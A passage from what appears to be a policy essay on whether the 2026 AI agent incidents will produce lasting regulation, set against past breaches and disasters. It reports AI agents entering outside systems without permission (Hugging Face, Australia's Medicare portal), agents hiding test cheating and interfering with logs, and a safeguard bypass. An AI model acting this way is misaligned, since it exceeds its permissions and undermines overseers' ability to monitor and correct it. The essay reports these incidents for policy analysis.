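Chernobyl met all five. Three Mile Island did not lead to a treaty, on this account, because the harm stayed in Pennsylvania and American regulators could fix what had gone wrong. The ozone case depended on preparation. Scientists warned of the danger in 1974, but governments did not agree to phase out the chemicals responsible until 1987, after the discovery of the hole over Antarctica and after DuPont, a leading producer, had developed profitable substitutes. COVID-19 crossed every border, and the World Health Organization already existed. But governments disputed where the virus came from, and the pandemic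 treaty took more than three years to negotiate and has no means of enforcement.

The study has the weaknesses of any small comparison. The authors chose cases that are well documented and that writers on AI often mention. With five conditions and only a handful of cases, many other explanations would fit equally well. The authors also already knew the outcomes when they judged whether each condition was met. They admit that the conditions overlap and call the result a "rough map", not a way to make predictions.

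Fukushima, which the essay mentions only in passing, is the hardest case to explain. It had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear and the IAEA still existed, yet no new treaty followed. One explanation is that very little of the harm crossed a border. Another is that governments had already filled the obvious gap in 1986, so the next treaty would have had to regulate how countries build and run reactors, which governments are more reluctant to let others control. The essay does not choose between these explanations.

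### Which differences seem to matter

The same approach works for domestic law, with the same risk of choosing conditions to fit the outcomes. The table rates eight events on four differences that recur in these histories. The ratings are judgements, and another reader might change several.

| Event | Standing regulator | Prepared text | Visible harm | Clear blame | First binding response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
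| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Partly | Mostly fear | Yes | Emergency planning rules in force after 19 months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 (international response) | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Act signed five weeks after WorldCom's admission |
| Equifax, 2017 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Free credit freezes in law after eight months |
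| Optus and Medibank, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Higher penalties in law after ten weeks |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | None after 30 months |
| Coupang, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Higher penalties in law after about three months |

Having a draft ready seems to matter most for speed. Every response that took less than six months either adapted an existing draft or changed a number in an existing law. The lack of a draft also helps explain why Fukushima did not lead to a treaty. But a draft is not enough by itself, as the many American notification bills show.

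The response to a breach or accident depends most on whether a regulator already exists. Australia and South Korea each had a national privacy regulator with the power to seek or impose penalties, so legislators only needed to raise the maximum penalty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could rewrite its own requirements after Three Mile Island. The United States has no equivalent regulator for personal data, so Congress would have to settle its old disputes over jurisdiction and preemption before it could consider penalties.

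Visible harm and clear blame are weaker predictors of lasting regulation. The attacks on Synnovis and Change Healthcare both disrupted medical care, yet neither has produced a binding security duty. Clear blame probably helps most when it falls on a named company, as it did with Optus and Coupang. Blaming a foreign intelligence service tends to lead to sanctions and diplomacy instead, which may be one reason SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon produced so little lasting regulation.

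The type of obligation a new law puts on companies may matter more than any of these. The fastest responses to breaches, in Australia, South Korea and the American states, were all penalties or notice requirements, which cost a company little until it loses data. Laws that make companies spend money on security in advance have been slow everywhere. The EU's first directive, the British bill and CIRCIA, which requires only reports but needs a new system to receive them, have each taken about five years or more. Slow security law therefore looks like a general problem, not just an American one.

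The lack of a general federal penalty or notice requirement for breaches, even after one as large as Equifax, looks more specifically American, as does the ease of reversing rules. The FCC ended the security duty for telephone companies in a single vote. In Europe, the Commission published its plan to loosen breach reporting in November 2025, and national governments were still working on the text eleven months later, in a process that anyone could follow and oppose.

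## What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

Criminals and spies committed the breaches in the record so far. In 2026, some intruders were AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. They got into outside computer systems, in several cases while their developers were testing them. By 6 December, these incidents had led to dozens of proposals in Washington and a voluntary agreement with the White House, but no new federal requirements for the companies that build the agents.

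### The incidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony that about 700 of the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI had launched took part. Witnesses described the harm as unauthorised access to another company's systems.

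A month earlier an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Other frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable models, had similar incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and mentions a testing incident at Meta.

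Some people who work on AI safety had long expected a warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe that could convince governments of a larger danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that the 2026 incidents were "our warning shots". Few people will have felt any effect, which by Birkland's reasoning makes a strong response less likely. But responsibility was clearer than after most breaches, because the intruder was the developer's own system and the developer could not blame foreign spies.

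### Orders and drafts from before the break-in

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. One clause rules out using the order as authority for compulsory licensing or approval.

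The White House postponed signing a nearly identical version of the order in late May, after inviting AI executives to attend, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The companies won a large reduction, though not to 14 days, and joining the scheme was voluntary.

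In August the White House gave a handful of technology companies an outline of the scheme but did not publish it, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the outline's release, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

On 4 June two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to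 explain how they respond to safety incidents. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also extend the 2015 information-sharing law through fiscal year 2035.

The draft ran into the same dispute over preemption that had defeated the federal breach notification bills. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models. That put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois at risk, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded. Trahan's office said state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the bill turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling.

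*House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 25 June 2026) covered another House bill, which would have required developers to report dangerous capabilities. So members of Congress already had proposals on incidents, audits and reporting when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Kingdon considered ready proposals a condition for passing a law in a crisis.

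### Congress from July to September

House members unveiled two bills on 23 July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) linked the bill to the break-in. California's legislature had passed a kill-switch requirement in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

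The other bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed from their June draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. They had narrowed the preemption clause, which won over some critics. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

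The break-in did not prompt the FRONTIER Act, but one of the bill's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, tried to adapt it in response. In August he sought a September committee vote and new language on containment, which means keeping a model inside its test environment (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Of all the proposals that summer, this one came closest to addressing the cause of the incident.

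On 3 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would give NIST, the federal science agency, a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents, covering checks on what agents do, tamper-proof logs and an inventory of every agent (Sabin, 2026, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). Compliance would be voluntary for most organisations, though the sponsors wanted companies bidding for federal contracts to meet the standards. The bill's supporters included Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software and could gain from such standards. The bill concentrates on organisations that deploy agents, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a developer's own test.

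By mid-September, there were dozens of AI bills in Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An AI bill can pass at least one chamber when the victims are easy to identify. In January, the Senate passed a measure allowing people to sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of them (Steptoe, 2026, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*). That bill applies to the individuals who make or share the images and places no requirements on frontier developers.

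### A resignation and the case against new law

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. His resignation seems to have influenced some senators more than the break-in had. LaCasse cites unnamed sources who told Semafor that the resignation was the main motive for a bill that Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating with two senior Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. The sources called the bill the only realistic chance of AI safety legislation before the November midterm elections.

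Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. People close to a negotiation have reasons to dramatize it, but the resignation may still have revived the earlier bill, as the break-in at California's state data centre revived Simitian's notification proposal in 2002.

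Republican leaders rejected the warning. Trump called the alarm a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. They also made three arguments against new laws, one of which other senators took up at a hearing on 30 September.

Johnson argued that companies could regulate themselves and would slow down if they wanted to. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Not all developers agreed with Johnson. OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass "foundational" safety legislation, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote publicly in favour of mandatory national requirements. A company that expects regulation may prefer one federal law, written while it has influence, to many state laws.

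Trump argued that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and his June order told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, partly agreed at the hearing, since negligence, product liability and consumer protection law may all apply. But criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" unless Congress acted. He suggested making companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless, when AI agents kill or physically injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

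The third argument was about China. Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, told the hearing that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents run loose. The argument is strongest against a halt to development and much weaker against a duty to report incidents, which need not slow anyone down.

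Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the attack. He said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Hawley thought developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, as Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The bill would set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced models for dangers that include loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally, and the bill would ensure that it continued.

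The witnesses also described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, a precaution many American utilities had neglected before the 2023 attack at Aliquippa.

Little of this changed the timetable. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, had already said that he did not see a bill reaching a vote. On 16 September, about two months after the break-in, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut".

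### The White House accord and the companies' own changes

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Under the accord, each company should have:

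- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord fits the incidents better than most of the bills did, because it covers models that reach external systems during testing. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text allows for Congress to turn the measures into law eventually.

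In early October Trump announced a task force of senior officials to oversee the work (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, or until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the meeting did not discuss any new law or rule to penalise it.

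On 3 December the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and should aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The companies have only promised to meet these deadlines, since the accord is "nonbinding", according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in accounting before Enron collapsed.

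OpenAI had made changes before then. According to its own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. These measures directly address the weakness that the July break-in exposed. OpenAI adopted them faster than any legislature could have, but it could drop them just as fast. The telephone companies' security improvements after Salt Typhoon, which the Federal Communications Commission accepted in place of a rule, had the same drawback.

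### Opinion polls and the midterm elections

Public support for regulating AI was already high before the incidents. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In December 2026 Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The pollsters asked different questions, so the gap between 80 and 91 per cent does not measure the effect of the incidents.

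The elections may have changed how much AI matters to voters, which cannot be inferred from their support for guardrails. More than half of voters considered AI a major issue in midterm polling, and 43 per cent trusted neither party to manage it, according to a press release quoted in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Members of Congress who were promoting AI safety issued the release, so they had reason to choose the most striking figures. Still, voters seldom rank data breaches among the main issues in an election.

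Those members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. Seven of its 26 founders are Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulation. A caucus cannot amend a bill or send one to the floor, but the group plans to bring in independent experts and brief members quickly after an incident, which could help keep attention on the subject. Its launch statement cited the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's incidents.

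### Three rival bills in December

The bills that followed the elections are much stronger than the summer's. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
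|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs federal approval before it releases an advanced model |
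| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI, the government's existing centre for testing AI, limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary scheme in the June order may work more like an approval process than its text implies.

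None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and in July its sponsors narrowed that clause. Hashim and colleagues call the clause's disappearance "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The FRONTIER Act may have lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte, over the change. He is not formally on the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking. In the breach notification disputes, Republicans and business groups wanted preemption of state laws most, so a bill without it gives them less reason to agree.

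Hashim and colleagues' main objection to the SAFE AI Act is that most of its provisions would start only after 18 months, which they consider far too slow for AI. That would be quick for a cybersecurity law. CIRCIA's reporting duty, an obvious model for AI incident reports, has not taken effect more than four and a half years after Congress passed the law.

### State reporting laws and the incidents they miss

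California already had a binding duty to report AI incidents when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

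1. Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and death or injury results.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

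An agent that enters another company's systems and injures nobody falls outside the first three but might meet the fourth. Chris Painter, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, told senators that the OpenAI agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on their test and to interfere with logs. But a developer could argue that hiding its agents' cheating does not make mass casualties more likely, and the developer makes the initial judgment on whether an incident qualifies. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law keeps these reports out of public records. The state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027.

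New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of these incidents.

Rules that require reports only after confirmed harm can therefore miss the incidents that are most useful as warnings. The prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor, so a rule limited to serious harm might never have required a report. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the September hearing, worried that many AI incidents never become public. It would be better to require a report whenever certain events occur, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission or disabling the tools that monitor it, whether or not harm is confirmed. The drawback would be more reports, many of them trivial, which companies also predict for CIRCIA.

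Breach notification laws bind the organisation that held the data, so after an intrusion by an AI agent, the victim would have to report it and the developer would not. Legislators assumed that the intruder would be a criminal who would not report anything.

California did pass new laws after the break-in. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. These too were existing proposals, introduced in early 2025. Neither contains a kill switch, and the full system is not due for more than two years.

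### Lawsuits

Courts can act under existing laws. On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the break-in was serious.

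California filed its own lawsuit on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, reported the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protection. The claim concerns OpenAI's conduct before the incident, which a reporting duty does not cover. If the state wins or settles, OpenAI could face specific security duties and outside checks for many years, as ChoicePoint and Equifax did under their settlements. Those requirements would bind only OpenAI, but a judgment could persuade other developers that they face the same liability.

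### Australia and the European Union

By November, Australia's government was planning tougher AI rules but had not yet imposed any new duty on developers. Its existing reporting laws mostly apply to the organisation that is attacked, which in the Medicare case was part of the government. Australia raised its privacy penalties ten weeks after the Optus breach, but it could do that by changing a figure in an existing law. It has no comparable law on frontier AI developers that it could amend.

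Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI and several rivals signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, a few weeks after the break-in.

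The EU's definition of a serious incident has some of the same limits as California's. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of personal data might qualify as a rights violation, but an intrusion with little stolen and nothing damaged might not. The Act also exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market, which could exclude some incidents during evaluations.

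The US government has discouraged other countries from going further. In early September, as Hawley was preparing his inquiry, American officials urged the G20 group of large economies to take a hands-off approach to AI.

### The position on 6 December 2026

| Measure | Origin | Does it bind AI developers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty to report serious AI incidents | Before the break-in | Yes | In force since August 2025 |
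| California's SB 53 | Before | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Before | No | In force, with voluntary access for the government |
| New York's RAISE Act | Before | Not yet | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Proposed before, signed after | Not yet | Deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |
| White House accord | After | No | First deadlines on 31 December |
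| AI Kill Switch bill and Stop Rogue AI Act | After | No | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed before, revised after | No | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act | After | No | A draft and a new bill |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | After | Only OpenAI, if the state wins | Pending |

Every duty on developers already in force dates from before the break-in, so none can count as a lasting rule that followed the incidents, however long it remains.

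Any federal bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, which Democrats will control. New York's law takes effect on 1 January, so a state will probably impose the next duty on American AI developers.

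## What the breach record implies for AI

Nobody can yet know whether the AI incidents of 2026 will lead to a lasting federal duty on AI developers. A forecast can start from the base rate, which is the share of the nine breaches that were followed by a rule that passes the five-year test.

### Coding the nine breaches

| Breach | New federal statute | Binding federal duty took effect | In force in December 2026 | Lasting state duty |
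|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChoicePoint, 2005 | No | No | – | Yes: notification laws |
| Target, 2013 | No | No | – | Yes: Kentucky's notification law |
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM), 2015 | Yes | Yes, on agencies | Yes | No |
| Equifax, 2017 | Yes | Yes, on credit bureaus | Yes | Yes: New York's security rules |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | CIRCIA, in part | Yes, on agencies, listed companies and software suppliers | Yes, except for suppliers | No |
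| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | CIRCIA | Yes, on pipelines | Yes | No |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | No | No | – | No |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | No | No | – | Too early: New York's hospital rules |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | No | Yes, on telephone carriers | No | No |

The table omits settlements because each bound only the firm that signed it. Several entries are judgement calls. Kentucky passed its notification law four months after the Target breach became public, but 46 states already had such laws and Kentucky might have passed one anyway. CIRCIA adds nothing to the count of duties because its reporting requirement has not taken effect. SolarWinds counts as a success only because of the duties on federal agencies.

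By this coding, four of the nine breaches led to a lasting federal duty. The duties that followed OPM and SolarWinds bind only the government. Only the other two bind companies, as a law on AI developers would have to. Equifax led to free credit freezes, and Colonial led to the pipeline directives.

### From nine cases to a probability

Two out of nine is 22 per cent, but a raw share is a poor guide with so few cases. If none of the nine had led to a lasting duty, the raw share would imply that no future breach could. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before dividing, so the estimate after s successes in n cases is (s + 1) / (n + 2). Two successes in nine give 3/11, or 27 per cent.

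Laplace's formula comes from treating the underlying rate, p, as unknown and assuming that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. The chance of s successes and n − s failures in a given order is p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s), so values of p that fit the cases better become more likely. The result is a curve called a beta distribution, with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1, and Laplace's formula gives its average. Cutting off 5 per cent of the area under the curve at each end leaves a 90 per cent interval for the underlying rate.

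| What counts as success | Cases | Estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting federal duty on companies | 2 of 9 | 27% | 9–51% |
| Lasting federal duty on anyone | 4 of 9 | 45% | 22–70% |
| Lasting federal or state duty on anyone | 6 of 9 | 64% | 39–85% |
| Federal duty on companies, breaches at least five years old | 2 of 6 | 38% | 13–66% |
| Federal duty on anyone, breaches at least five years old | 4 of 6 | 63% | 34–87% |
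| Federal or state duty on anyone, breaches at least five years old | 6 of 6 | 88% | 65–99% |

The estimate ranges from 27 to 88 per cent depending on what counts, so anyone who quotes a single figure should state the definition behind it. All six older breaches led to a lasting duty of some kind, but Kentucky's was a law that most states already had, and the duties that followed the OPM and SolarWinds breaches cost companies nothing.

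The count excludes the three recent breaches. That is reasonable for Change Healthcare, since the department could still issue its security rule, but Salt Typhoon should be counted because the FCC has already withdrawn the rule that followed it. With Salt Typhoon included, two of seven breaches led to a lasting federal duty on companies, which gives a probability of 33 per cent by Laplace's rule. About 30 per cent seems a reasonable starting estimate for such a duty.

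The intervals are too narrow because the method assumes each breach is an independent draw with the same odds. SolarWinds and Colonial came five months apart and are linked to the same statute. The estimates are also too high for ordinary breaches, since all nine breaches studied are famous.

Laplace recognized another limit of the rule. He applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would put the odds far higher. A count of past events is a good guide only when nothing else is known, and we know a good deal about AI.

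### The Colonial clock and the AI clock

Colonial is the best case for comparing speed because it produced both the fastest and the slowest federal duty of the nine. For AI, the count could start on either of two dates. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026 and that OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. The table uses the earlier date.

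| Step after Colonial | Time from the attack | Same point on the AI clock | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding directive | 20 days | 5 August 2026 | No equivalent |
| Statute signed | 312 days | 24 May 2027 | Bills, none passed |
| Statute's reporting duty in force | At least five years and nine months | April 2032 | – |

By 6 December, the count for AI had reached 143 days. None of the nine breaches had produced a federal statute that quickly. Congress took about six months after OPM and eight after Equifax, so the lack of an AI statute is weak evidence of failure. The lack of anything like a directive is stronger evidence. TSA could act in 20 days because it already had emergency powers over pipelines, and no agency has a similar power to order AI developers to report incidents or secure their tests.

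The government does have one fast tool, export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. In June, a month before the break-in, it imposed them on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff, until officials lifted the restrictions two weeks later. The order came faster than TSA's response, but it was a one-off that covered two products and created no standing duty. Klonick cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that export controls already work as a kill switch, with serious due process problems.

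The bottom row of the table is the most worrying for AI. Biden signed CIRCIA in March 2022, almost four years and nine months ago and eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An AI law that left the details to an agency, as CIRCIA did, could easily take effect after the systems it was written for had gone out of use.

### Where the analogy fails

Most of the breached companies were victims, even if careless ones, but OpenAI ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face and had lowered the agents' safeguards for the test. This clearer blame raises the estimated chance of lasting regulation.

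The OpenAI incident raises the chance of lasting regulation less than one might expect, because OpenAI had the fullest account of what happened and published its own version. Klonick argues that the company presented a containment failure as proof of its models' ability, so its apology also served as advertising. On this view, Congress is turning to kill switches to stop machines that are too powerful, when the problem was a company's lax security. Klonick probably understates the model's role. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on AI policy, points out that OpenAI's model found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. Still, a careless company with a very capable model is a good reason for the duties Klonick recommends, such as security standards for internal tests, outside audits and liability for harm to third parties.

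There are also far fewer frontier AI developers than hospitals or water systems. *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* reports that the House kill-switch bill would reach only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI. That might be a handful of companies, compared with the 316,000 organisations in CISA's proposal. Regulators could deal with each company individually, as TSA does with pipelines, which raises the odds that a rule would work and last. But a few very rich companies can also lobby together easily, which Olson would expect to lower the odds that a strict rule passes. According to Kahn and Forlini, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the leading developers of wanting complicated safety rules that only they could meet. If he is right, a federal law is more likely to pass and to last, but it would serve partly to keep out smaller rivals.

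Few people felt any harm from the July break-in. This lowers the estimate only moderately, because visible harm was a weak predictor of regulation after the breaches.

California already imposes a duty on developers. Existing state laws give Congress tested text to copy, but they could also revive the preemption dispute that blocked the breach notification bills. On balance, they probably make a federal duty slightly less likely.

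The speed of AI development lowers the odds that any particular rule stays useful for five years, and it may tempt legislators to leave everything to an agency. But it also produces more incidents, and each one is another chance to act. The nine breaches were spread over almost twenty years, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed intrusions by their models within about three weeks. If three incidents each had an independent 27 per cent chance of leading to a lasting duty, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.73³, or about 61 per cent. They are not independent, because the same Congress and the same president respond to all of them, so the true increase over 27 per cent is much smaller.

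President Trump is the largest obstacle to mandatory AI rules. He opposes them and can point to the White House accord as a substitute. Democrats will control the next Congress, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

These differences slightly raise the estimated chance that a federal duty on AI developers will follow the 2026 incidents and last five years, from a starting figure of about 30 per cent to perhaps 35. Clear blame, the small number of companies and the likelihood of further incidents slightly outweigh the president's opposition and the lack of a regulator. Someone who gave the president's opposition more weight could reasonably estimate 20 per cent.

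### Three paths

A lasting duty can still be a weak one, so it helps to divide the possibilities by what a rule would demand. A rough split is:

- **25 per cent:** the window opens, and a lasting federal duty makes developers do clearly more than they already do.
- **45 per cent:** companies shape the response to suit themselves. In about 10 of these 45 points the result is a binding but undemanding duty, and in the other 35 it is a voluntary scheme.
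- **30 per cent:** the window closes and no federal response lasts.

These figures are judgements. The breach record supports their general size but can't fix them to within ten points.

#### The window opens

People who write about AI risk have tried to list what a warning shot needs to change policy, and one of the lists has eight conditions. The event has to be likely to happen and come early enough for a response to matter. It should be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against unrestrained development instead of making them want more AI. A credible policy also has to be ready.

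The July break-in did well on the tests of attribution and ready policies. Within days, Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* set out the campaign group Public Citizen's requests for incident reporting, independent evaluations and oversight before release. The break-in failed the visceral test. The test of surprise is hard to judge because AI safety researchers had predicted this kind of event for years, but many officials seem to have been startled.

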